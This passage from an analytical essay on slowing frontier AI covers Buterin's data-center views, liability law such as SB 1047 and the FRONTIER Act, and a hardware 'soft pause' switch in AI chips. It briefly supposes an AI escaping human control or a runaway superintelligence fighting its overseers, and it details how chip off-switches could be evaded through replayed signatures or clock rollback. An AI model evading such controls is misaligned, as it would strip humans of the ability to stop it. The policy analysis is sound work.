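Slowing everyone equally wouldn't shrink such a lead. If both companies moved at half speed, they would be a year apart instead of six months, and the leader would still become six times as capable as its rival. Rivals and the public would have ten weeks to respond at that stage instead of five, which is still a short time. A limit narrows the gap only if it slows the leader more than the others, as a cap on data center size would. It also has to do so before growth takes off, because a company with a decisive lead may have no reason to obey.

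### When an AI company asks for a pause

By June 2026 a leading AI developer was also calling for restraint. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* describes two opposing responses. Supporters think verifiable restraint by the leading laboratories would be wise, provided that people outside the companies have a real say. Opponents say that working AI systems have already disproved the premises of the case for doom, that people need practical experience to build defences against misuse, and that it makes no sense to regulate something nobody has built yet.

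The point about experience is the best of these. Developers learned how users trick chatbots largely by letting people use them, and a laboratory that had never released one would know much less. But during a pause in developing more powerful models, researchers could go on testing the existing ones, and would have longer to do it before new ones replaced them. Experience with current systems also can't disprove a claim about much more capable ones, since a system too weak to escape human control will look safe whether or not it would escape if it could.

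An AI company near the front of the field keeps its position if it persuades everyone to stop. By the logic of Verdon's capture argument, its call to stop looks more like a bid for power than a sacrifice. An agreement among a few companies to hold back a product also looks a lot like a cartel, and Andreessen lists cartels among his enemies.

Yet an honest company would also ask for a common limit, because if it stopped alone, its customers would go to competitors and AI would reach the dangerous stage at about the same time. Since a company has good reason to want a common limit whether it worries about the world or its rivals, outsiders can learn more from the kind of limit it supports. A company that wants to protect its lead should prefer a rule that leaves everyone where they are and dislike inspections by people it didn't choose. If Anthropic accepted a cap that let smaller competitors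 catch up, accusing it of seeking a monopoly would be much harder.

### From a pause button to "quite net good"

Buterin's public statements about slowing AI changed in less than a year. On 16 December 2025, Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centers. Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). His concerns included jobs, children's development and the power of technology billionaires.

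Buterin replied on X the next day. Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*, reports his view that policymakers and engineers should concentrate on a "pause button" instead of slowing AI immediately. The button would cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks became more acute. He also wanted people to distinguish between very large data centers and small ones, and suggested that limits on the large ones could be a safer way to slow AI. (Basu's subheading says almost the opposite, that such limits could hurt small data centers. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) describes him as emphasizing the button and the decentralization of computing power, which fits the body of Basu's article better.)

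The moratorium had little support in the political centre. Leicht writes that when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez later introduced their bill, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours, using terms like "idiocy" and "China First". The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy with the bill's concerns. Leicht doubts that an alliance between the populist left and right can win over enough moderates, and points out that past ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made little progress.

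Opponents of data centers had more success in getting local votes. In 28 of the 41 measures that Americans decided on 3 November 2026, a "yes" meant limiting construction through a ban or moratorium. Sanders then repeated his demand for a national one. Five days after the vote, Buterin wrote that he disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement. Frances reports three reasons, which Buterin said he could give without any "doomer arguments":

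- The delay would be short. Buterin expects algorithms to keep improving, so that within four years, and "probably sooner", existing data centers could match what a larger build-out would achieve in two.
- People need the time to protect themselves against cyberattacks and biological risks.
- Science would lose little. Many things besides AI hold research back, so a year's delay in AI would delay research by "much less than one year".

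He concluded that a slowdown in the largest build-outs "seems quite net good". Even if it were a mistake, he thought it would be no worse than "10+ other political things".

His two statements conflict on whether to slow AI now. In December 2025 he wanted to prepare for a slowdown that might be necessary later, but by November 2026 he thought an immediate slowdown would probably do more good than harm. His position in the March debate was between the two, since he already preferred eight years to four but wasn't sure people could choose.

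The two statements otherwise agree. Both are aimed at the largest data centers, and he could call a slowdown good while still preferring the button. The button would burden society little until someone pressed it, whereas slowing data center construction would be a burden from the start, even if the danger never came. But a slowdown might also make the button more effective. Nobody has yet fitted the world's AI chips with such a switch, and every data center filled with ordinary chips in the meantime adds computing power that the button couldn't turn off.

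Leicht would start with transparency and independent audits, then add narrow rules to fix the problems auditors find. He leaves open what governments should do if auditors find a system too dangerous to run anywhere. Governments would then want a way to stop it, such as the button, and it would be too late to start designing one.

### Testing the claim about algorithms

Buterin's third reason is plausible for research that depends mostly on things other than AI. Suppose a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, and next year's AI would cut the design time to six months. If that AI arrives a year late, scientists can still design the drug with today's tools, and patients get it at most six months later. His reasoning is weaker for AGI. A system that could run thousands of laboratories would remove many of the obstacles that slow research now, so delaying it by a year might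 delay scientific progress by almost a year.

The claim that four years of better algorithms can replace two years of building is easier to put into numbers. Let better algorithms make each chip *a* times as useful every year, and let construction multiply the number of chips by *h* every year. With construction, developers can do (*a* × *h*)² times as much after two years as they can today. With only today's chips, they can do *a* to the power T times as much after T years. These are equal when:

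T = 2 × (1 + ln *h* / ln *a*)

If *a* and *h* are equal, T is exactly four years. Buterin therefore assumes that algorithms improve at least as fast as companies add chips, and his "probably sooner" requires them to improve faster. The table uses some invented rates.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in chips | Time for today's data centers to catch up with two years of building |
|---|---|---|
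| 5 times | 3 times | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | 4 years |
| 3 times | 5 times | 4.9 years |
| 2 times | 4 times | 6 years |

Buterin's estimate is reasonable if the two rates are close, but it could easily be wrong by a year or two. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. If a freeze on construction left them short of compute and the yearly gain from algorithms fell from threefold to twofold, matching two years of ninefold annual growth would take about 6.3 years. Leicht's view that hardware keeps holding back the next jump in capability also counts against the estimate, because some methods may not work at all on today's data centers. But owners can put newer chips into existing data centers. If that gave them 30% more compute a year and algorithms still improved threefold annually, catching up would take about 3.2 years.

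How long the freeze lasts matters even more. When the two rates are equal, stopping construction halves the speed of progress. If the freeze lasts two years and companies then resume building at their old pace, AI ends up one year behind where it would have been, because algorithms kept improving. If construction never resumes, the delay keeps growing, and developers need 20 years to do what would have taken 10. A slowdown would also have to cover most places where companies might build. If one county bans data centers, companies may just build in the next county, which delays AI only by the time it takes to find another site.

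Even a correct estimate wouldn't show that a slowdown is worthwhile. If algorithms improve very quickly, a freeze barely delays either the benefits of AI or its dangers, so people get hardly any extra time to prepare. If algorithms improve slowly, people get more time but also wait longer for the benefits. Buterin's case therefore rests mainly on his other two reasons, that people would use an extra year to make the world safer and that science would lose much less than a year of progress.

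## Liability and size thresholds as lighter forms of oversight

Legal liability is a lighter form of oversight than a freeze on data centers, because developers can build without permission and pay only if they cause harm. A freeze burdens careful and careless developers alike. In *d/acc*, Buterin would try liability first and turn to a soft pause only if liability proved too weak. He points out that libertarian-leaning economists often like liability, since lawmakers can write a general rule against causing damage without predicting which technology will cause it.

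He considers four groups who might pay: the users of an AI system, the deployers who run it as a service, the developers who build it, and the owners of any equipment it takes over.

### One hijacking, four defendants

Suppose a man using a false name downloads an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to run. He fine-tunes it until it stops refusing requests, connects it to agent software and tells it to make money. The agent breaks into a haulage company's servers through a flaw the company has ignored for eight months, then uses the servers to attack other firms. The haulage company loses $10 million and the other firms lose $40 million.

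Buterin thinks users are the best people to hold liable, because they decide what the AI is for. User liability also encourages the "mecha suits" he wants, since a user who may have to pay damages will prefer an agent that checks with him first. It also gives developers little reason to keep models secret or spy on their customers. But the man in the example has only $50,000, and his victims don't know his name. Even if they found him, they would recover only 0.1% of their losses. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is big enough to sue, and that companies will design their products for that customer. This argument works for AI products sold to customers such as banks, but not for free models.

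Deployers can watch what their systems do, and liability gives them a reason to cut off an agent that misbehaves. In the example, the man ran the model himself, so there was no separate deployer. If he had paid a hosting start-up to run it, the victims could sue the start-up, but a start-up with $2 million could cover only 4% of the damage. Liability would also give hosting companies a reason to demand identification from all their users and monitor what they do. Buterin wants liability close to the user partly to avoid this.

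The developer of the open model may well have $50 million. Liability would give it a reason to test the model before release, but also a reason never to publish one, since it can't supervise copies on other people's computers. Buterin's answer is to "tax" control. People may build things they don't control, but if they do control what they build, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes". A company that runs a model on its own servers can see requests and close accounts, so it would have to use some of that power to prevent crime. A company that has published its model can no longer do either, so its duty would be much smaller and the victims' claim against it would probably fail.

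Under this principle, companies can escape their duties by giving control away. Buterin isn't very worried about this, because he expects the most powerful models to stay closed. But developers fully control the decision to publish a model, and nobody can reverse it. The law could reasonably impose a heavy duty on developers when they make that decision.

The haulage company is the easiest of the four to sue. The victims know who it is, it probably has money or insurance, and they can sue it even though the model was open and the user anonymous. Buterin calls this kind of liability under-explored and likes it because it would push people everywhere to secure their computers. Suppose proper maintenance costs the company $200,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a hijacking from 1% to 0.5%. If the company bears only its own $10 million loss, maintenance saves it an average of $50,000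 a year, which is less than it costs. If the company must also pay for the other firms' $40 million in losses, the average saving rises to $250,000 a year, which is more than maintenance costs.

This stops working if the company is poor. If it has only $20 million to lose, maintenance would save it $100,000 a year, which is again less than the maintenance costs. Small hospitals and town water companies may be in this position. *d/acc* also leaves open whether a careful owner should pay when an agent exploits a flaw that nobody knew about. Buterin proposed owner liability for catastrophes, so a court might decide that $50 million of damage isn't enough to trigger it.

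### California's hundred-million-dollar line

California came close to making the largest developers liable in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result as its developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer had to take reasonable care that other people's modifications didn't make the model dangerous.

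Developers also had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The harms covered included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, so the $50 million hijacking would have been far below that threshold. California's attorney general could seek damages, plus a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass this liability to their users, which is nearly the reverse of Buterin's preference.

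Investors with large stakes in crypto led much of the opposition to SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz set up the website stopsb1047.com. The start-up investor Y Combinator, whose head, Garry Tan, has said he made $2.4 billion from an investment in Coinbase, organized a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called that claim "categorically false". Both firms also said they were defending small companies against a plot by the market leaders, but at that stage Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all lobbying against the bill or belonged to groups that were.

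Most of the investors' arguments had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, but one clause would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and payment details, including crypto wallet addresses, of customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model.

In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and would soon cover many start-ups. The firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The threshold for training a model from scratch was 10²⁶ operations, more than three times as high. The letter argued more convincingly that more companies would cross a fixed threshold as they spent more on training. Several start-ups in the firm's portfolio had already raised well over $100 million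 to train models, although a company with that much money can presumably afford an auditor.

Claims about the bill's effect on open models were even less accurate. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill's shutdown requirement would severely penalize open developers, who can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Precautionary Empire* nonetheless lists "banning open source" among the bill's obligations.

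Buterin disagreed that the bill threatened open source, because its cost threshold exempted all but the most powerful models. He wrote that even Llama 3 was probably under it. He was right about the open models of the day, but a later one could have exceeded the threshold, and its developer would have had to worry about what strangers might do with it. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI" for this reason, which is a more plausible fear than a ban.

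The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought that regulating only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used for risky work. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the safeguards mostly meant having a policy, publishing it and following it.

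By January 2025 Buterin had come to share Newsom's doubt about size thresholds, and he described the bill as "overfitted to the present-day situation". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model, v3, for about $6 million, a seventeenth of California's threshold. With newer models such as OpenAI's o1, developers were also moving some of their spending from training to running the model for longer before it answers, which a threshold based on training cost doesn't count.

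The bill would have let a state agency update the threshold for the number of operations from 2027. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million, and the agency could not lower that figure to cover cheaper models. Suppose better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $11 million in two years and less than $4 million in three, while the leading companies would be spending more than ever. A fixed threshold could therefore catch more and more companies, as Andreessen Horowitz argued, and still miss dangerous models, as Newsom argued.

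### What legislators kept

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large AI companies to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. A California State Senate press release says it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, drops the training-cost test, and adds a separate revenue test for "large" developers. According to the definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal database, developers must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when they count operations. This closes part of the gap that Buterin noticed, but compute used to run a model still doesn't count.

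New York's legislators repealed the first version of their AI safety law and wrote a new one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which also sets separate disclosure rules for "large frontier developers". In Utah, a Republican bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The bill failed in the state senate after the Trump administration wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

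Congress has tried to settle whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each subject to its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

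| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access |

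These tiers protect small companies much better than SB 1047 did. They don't cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would let the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, which largely confirms Buterin's prediction that governments will exempt their own militaries.

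As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

So legislators have mostly kept the part of SB 1047 that Buterin criticized, the size threshold, and dropped the part closest to his own proposal. The FRONTIER Act still lets victims sue under ordinary law, but as Andreessen Horowitz's letter explains, California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have a contract. The issue may return, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has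 asked the new Congress for AI liability rules.

### Frightened developers and unpayable damages

Accelerationists object that liability scares off small developers. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called it practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody uses its model to do $500 million of damage. Andreessen Horowitz said that start-ups can afford fewer lawyers than large companies, and that the industry has no standard way to measure whether a model is safe.

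An early version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" of safety and a later one only reasonable care, as Lovely notes in *Lies and deception*, but the bill never required a guarantee. Courts would have compared a developer's precautions with those of companies making similarly powerful models. Still, a developer who can't tell in advance what a court will consider careful may decide not to publish, even if its model is harmless. Buterin accepts some of this concern and warns against putting liability everywhere, because "the little guy" should be able to innovate without fear of lawsuits.

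A legislature could protect hobbyists by basing the liability threshold on the size of the damage instead of the cost of training. If special liability began at $500 million of harm, a hobbyist with a weak model would have little to fear, and legislators wouldn't have to revise the threshold as training became cheaper. But a small developer whose model caused that much harm couldn't pay for it. The law could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers would then decide who may publish a model, and decentralists might object to that as much as to a licensing office.

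Some opponents of SB 1047 objected mainly to its timing. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* describes a scenario in which open models have become too dangerous to release and a large company releases one anyway. The essay concedes that the amended bill would then be among the "lightest touch" remedies, but says there was no sign of such a scenario yet in 2024.

People who fear losing control of AI think liability comes too late. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected cost to the world is $50 billion, but the expected cost to shareholders is only $1 billion because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They therefore have a financial reason to pay for only a small part of the precautions the risk warrants.

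Defenders of liability can reply that it changes behaviour long before a catastrophe. A company that secures its servers for fear of a $50 million lawsuit also protects them from an agent that intends greater harm. This helps if catastrophes start with the same weaknesses as ordinary accidents. It helps much less if humanity can't recover from the first serious accident, or if an army causes the catastrophe, since Buterin concedes that liability doesn't reach "above-the-law" actors.

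The law can also let officials intervene before damage occurs. SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to go to court over an imminent threat to public safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by showing that the danger remained. The developer could challenge either order in court. These limits would make it hard to prolong a suspension on a pretext, but the Secretary could still suspend one developer's work while letting a competitor continue.

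## How a pause switch in AI chips would work

Buterin's soft pause would stop large AI chips worldwide at once, whether or not their owners agreed. An order to suspend one developer's work, by contrast, takes effect only if that developer obeys, and it doesn't stop anyone else. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years when AI seems about to become dangerous. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* reported the idea in January 2025.

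In *d/acc*, Buterin claims that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A hundredfold gain seems optimistic, but a tenfold gain has happened at least once in a narrow field. Covid vaccines took about a year to produce, and a new vaccine often takes ten.

The simplest way to prepare for a pause is to register AI chips and verify where they are, so that governments know who has them and can order them switched off. But governments could exempt their own armies from the order. Buterin's more advanced version puts the switch in the chip itself, which makes exemptions much harder.

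### The weekly check

Buterin describes the mechanism in only a few sentences. A full procedure might go like this:

1. Manufacturers put a secure component in every industrial-scale AI chip. It holds the public keys of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
2. Each week, every body decides whether AI computing may continue. If so, it signs a short message that names the coming week, and publishes the signature.
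3. Data center operators download the three signatures and pass them to their chips.
4. The component checks the signatures. If all three are valid, the chip runs for another week. If any is missing or invalid, the chip stops until a full set arrives.

In pseudocode, the component's part is:

```
public_keys = [body_A, body_B, body_C]

at the start of each week:
    week = week number on the component's own clock
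    message = "AI chips may run in week " + week
    for key in public_keys:
        if there is no valid signature of message under key:
            stop the chip until a full set of signatures arrives
    let the chip run until the week ends
```

The code treats the three keys alike, and no chip can check who gets them. Whether one of the bodies is really non-military depends on who gets the keys.

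The message has to include the week number because a signature doesn't expire. If the bodies signed only "AI chips may run", a data center could save the first set of signatures and feed it to its chips every week, which security engineers call a replay attack. With the number included, the signatures for week 37 fail in week 38 because the message has changed, just as Alice's signature fails if Bob changes her 5 coins to 50.

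But the week number helps only if the component's clock is right. An owner who could set the clock back to week 37 could keep using the old signatures. Engineers could replace the clock with a counter that only moves forward, so that the component never accepts the same week twice. But an owner could still store spare chips for a year, save all 52 sets of signatures, and use them one set at a time to run the chips for another year after a pause began. So the component probably needs a clock that keeps running when the power is off, which would require a small battery and some protection against tampering.

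Many devices do without a clock by generating a random number and requesting a signature on it, since no old signature will match a new number. This wouldn't suit Buterin's purpose because each chip would generate a different number and need its own signature, which would let the bodies refuse to sign for a particular chip.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission to run that expires. If chips ran by default until they received a signed order to stop, the owner could block the order, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. If the chip needs regular permission instead, an owner who unplugs the network cable only makes it stop sooner.

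The length of each permission determines how quickly a pause can begin. If the bodies discover a danger just after they sign for a new week, the chips will run for up to seven more days. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need a firmware update every three months, though this interval could be changed. A chip could then keep running for about 13 weeks after the authorities decided to stop it. A week is fast compared with most government action, but it could be too slow if an AI system were already breaking into other computers.

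### One set of signatures for every chip

The message in the code names a week but no chip, owner or country, so signatures that keep a chip running in Texas will also keep one running in Shenzhen. Buterin calls such signatures "device-independent". A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, so a full set of three is 192 bytes, less than two text messages. If the bodies authorize one data center, anyone who obtains a copy of its signatures can use them too.

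This protects people who distrust the signers. The signers can't threaten to switch off just a newspaper's or a rival company's chips, because their only switch also turns off their allies' chips. The rule is therefore credibly neutral, which a licensing office can hardly be.

However, device-independent signatures don't fully rule out favouritism. Suppose the three bodies announce a pause and then secretly give one army the signatures for week 38. The signatures would work on everyone's chips, but nobody else would have them, and the army would have good reason to keep them secret. It would keep its advantage for that week unless someone leaked them.

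To deal with this, Buterin suggests an optional addition in which the component also requires a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain. The army's chips would then run only with signatures that anyone in the world could copy from a public ledger.

The component could in principle download the ledger and look for the signatures, but this is a lot of work for a small security circuit. With a suitable kind of zero-knowledge proof, a larger computer does the searching and produces a short proof that the component can check quickly. Zero-knowledge proofs can also keep information secret, but that adds little here because the signatures are public.

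The proof must also rule out a fake ledger that the army runs on its own computers. Ethereum treats an entry as final only after the owners of at least two-thirds of the ether deposited as security have backed it. A component that could check for their backing would reject a private imitation. It is understandable that Buterin makes this part optional, since it would make the chips depend on Ethereum as well as the three bodies. If the network stopped working for more than a week, the world's AI would stop too. Ethereum's rules also change from time to time, and a chip would have to keep recognizing valid entries for as long as people use it.

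If two rival governments agreed to pause, publication would also help each check that the other's chips are off. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove that an authority has issued a licence, but hard to prove that it hasn't. If chips accept only published signatures, both governments can look at the ledger. When it has no signatures for week 38, no chip with a working component can be running.

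Because the switch treats everyone equally, the signers can't exempt users who deserve it. If a hospital reads its scans with AI in a data center, a pause would stop that service along with the most reckless laboratory's work. Operators would know exactly when the week ended, so they could save their work, but many would have no replacement. The signers might therefore hesitate to use the switch until the danger was obvious, which could be too late.

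Anyone who wanted to exempt some chips would have to do it at the factory, by leaving out the component or giving those chips different keys. Buterin wants random inspections to catch this. An exemption built into thousands of chips is probably harder to hide than a clause in a secret order, if inspectors can get into military sites.

### Why laptops would keep running

Buterin would put the switch only in industrial-scale hardware. He wants to avoid a "dystopian effort" to put spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops, or to force harsh measures on small countries. He also sees the weekly check as a safeguard against later extending the scheme to consumer devices. The download would barely affect a data center, which is always online, but a laptop on a boat with no internet connection would stop working within a week. Consumers would hate this and complain to politicians.

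This safeguard may weaken as more devices stay online all the time. A phone could fetch 192 bytes a week without its owner knowing, and the download would annoy people mainly when something went wrong.

The exemption also explains why Buterin aims for 90–99% instead of 100%. If the switch covers a share *f* of the world's compute, using it leaves a share of 1 − *f* available.

| Share of compute covered | Size of the cut |
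|---|---|
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points, but it shrinks the computing power left running during a pause from 10% to 1%. Another tenfold reduction would require control of nine-tenths of that last 1%. Much of it would presumably be in people's homes or in countries that refused to take part, so the effort to control it would become dystopian at this point.

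Buterin argues that a 10- to 100-fold cut in available compute could easily decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast battle against the people trying to stop it. Over several generations of AI, quality has depended heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach. If an AI system had a million copies working in data centers, it might have between 10,000 and 100,000 the next week. The cut would help a lot if the system needed many copies to break into networks or run factories, but less if it had already made a plan that a few copies could finish.

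The signers couldn't choose a small cut in computing power for a small danger, because either every chip with a working component runs or none does. The size of the cut would depend on how many chips have one, and old chips without the component would keep running and make the cut smaller.

In his December 2025 reply to Sanders, which Asianet Newsable also reported, Buterin didn't want limits to hold back smaller data centers, so there is some doubt about where "industrial-scale" begins. If these data centers held 5% of the world's compute and bought chips without the switch, stopping every other chip would cut available compute only 20-fold. The reply didn't change the signature scheme, so the January 2025 text is still the detailed description of it.

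### How long a cut lasts

Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips that remain, so the effect of a cut wears off. Let *e* be the factor by which efficiency improves each year. (This is an ordinary variable, not the mathematical constant 2.718.) After *t* years, each chip can do *e* to the power *t* times as much useful work as it could on the day of the cut. Developers are back where they started when this equals the size of the cut, *c*. Taking logarithms gives:

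t = ln *c* / ln *e*

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*e*) | 10-fold cut lasts | 100-fold cut lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |

For a pause to last two years, the cut in compute has to equal the square of the yearly efficiency gain. If efficiency triples each year, the cut must be ninefold, which means stopping 89% of the world's compute. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the cut must be 36-fold, or 97%. Buterin's range of 90–99% therefore suits a two-year pause quite well if the yearly gain is between about threefold and tenfold. If the gain is larger than tenfold, even a 99% cut won't last two years.

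The rates in the table are assumptions, and the true rate could change once a pause began. Buterin's claim that four years of better algorithms could replace two years of building, which Frances reports, gives some idea of the rate he expects. It requires efficiency to improve at least as fast as companies would otherwise add compute. If they would have tripled their compute every year, *e* is at least 3, and better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut within 2.1 years. Faster improvement in algorithms would reduce the progress lost by not building data centers, but it would also make the effect of his switch wear off sooner.

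Buterin's rule that laptops catch up with supercomputers in about five years gives another estimate. If a supercomputer is *R* times as powerful as a laptop, the rule implies a total yearly gain equal to the fifth root of *R*, and a cut of *c* lasts:

t = 5 × ln *c* / ln *R*

If *R* is 100,000, the yearly gain is tenfold, which offsets a tenfold cut in one year and a hundredfold cut in two. If *R* is only 1,000, the yearly gain is about fourfold, and offsetting the same cuts takes 1.7 and 3.3 years. Buterin's rule combines better algorithms with faster laptops, which is one reason to expect a higher rate than for algorithms alone. This combined rate may be more relevant to a pause that lets people keep buying new laptops. The rule also limits how long a pause could work. A dangerous program that needs a supercomputer when the pause begins would run on an exempt laptop five years later, even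 if the signers never turned the chips back on.

The formula makes several assumptions that could be wrong by enough to matter:

- **Researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate.** They would have much less compute for experiments. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to twofold, a tenfold cut would last 3.3 years instead of 2.1.
- **Nobody adds compute outside the scheme.** If the remaining compute grew by 30% a year, a tenfold cut at *e* = 3 would last only 1.7 years.
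- **Every developer loses the same share.** A company that used 5% of the world's compute before a tenfold cut could return to its old size by renting half of what was left.

The last assumption is the weakest. A company couldn't easily train a large model on a million laptops in people's homes, because the machines would have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow connections. But if the remaining 10% included big data centers with chips that lack the switch, the richest developer might lose hardly any time. A pause therefore has to reduce the compute that anyone can gather in one place, as well as the world's total.

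### Licences, location checks and FlexHEG

A small change would turn Buterin's switch into a tool for controlling individual users. If each message authorized a single chip, such as "Chip 48213 may run in week 37", the signers could renew one chip's permission and not another's. Petrie and colleagues call this kind of permission an operating licence. They include it in a broader design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned them to explore.

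| Design | What it checks | Who can act | Can one user lose access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | Three signatures for the current week | Any one of the three bodies can stop all chips | No |
| Expiring licence | A signed permission for a chip, a developer or a training run | Whoever issues the licences | Yes |
| Location check | How fast messages travel between the chip and a computer in a known place | Whoever runs the known computers | Yes, if failing the check disables the chip |
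| FlexHEG | What the chip computes and sends | The owner, one government or a group of states, depending on the settings | Yes, if it includes licences, but not if everyone has the same rules |
| Fixed set | How many other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed | Whoever sets the limit in advance | No |

An **expiring licence** can cover all use of a chip or only risky uses, such as very large training runs. If it covers all use, it works as an off-switch for that chip. A developer might have to pass an audit to get a licence. If the developer later broke the rules, the authority would refuse to renew it, while competitors could continue. Refusing one company's licence is much less disruptive than stopping every data center in the world, but it gives the authority the power over individual companies that decentralists fear.

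The signature rule can limit the power to cut off users. Suppose five governments issue licences. If the chip needs only one signature, a user loses access only when all five governments refuse, which protects dissidents better. If it needs all five, any one government can cut the user off, which makes it harder for a friendly government to protect a dangerous project.

A **location check** relies on the speed of light. A computer in a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within 10 thousandths means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. A chip in Singapore could never pass as one near London, since a message takes at least 70 thousandths of a second to travel there and back. (This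 assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key to a computer near London.)

Petrie and colleagues say that a location check is typically precise only to the level of a country. That is enough to detect smuggling, and an owner who wants privacy can delay the chip's replies so that they show only that it is in a permitted region. A location check helps officials find chips but doesn't stop them from running, so it suits the simpler version of a pause, in which governments order owners to switch their chips off.

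Chips could also go into a restricted mode when they failed the check. Whoever ran the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages. To prevent this, chips could contact the landmarks anonymously, so the operator wouldn't know which chip to ignore. But the operator could refuse to answer any chip that didn't identify itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips use landmarks in several states, so that no single state could cut a chip off.

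**FlexHEG** is the most ambitious of these designs. A sealed case would contain the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor, which could monitor everything that entered or left the AI chip. If anyone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and might destroy the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building these parts into new chips, retrofitting existing ones, and changing only the firmware or software.

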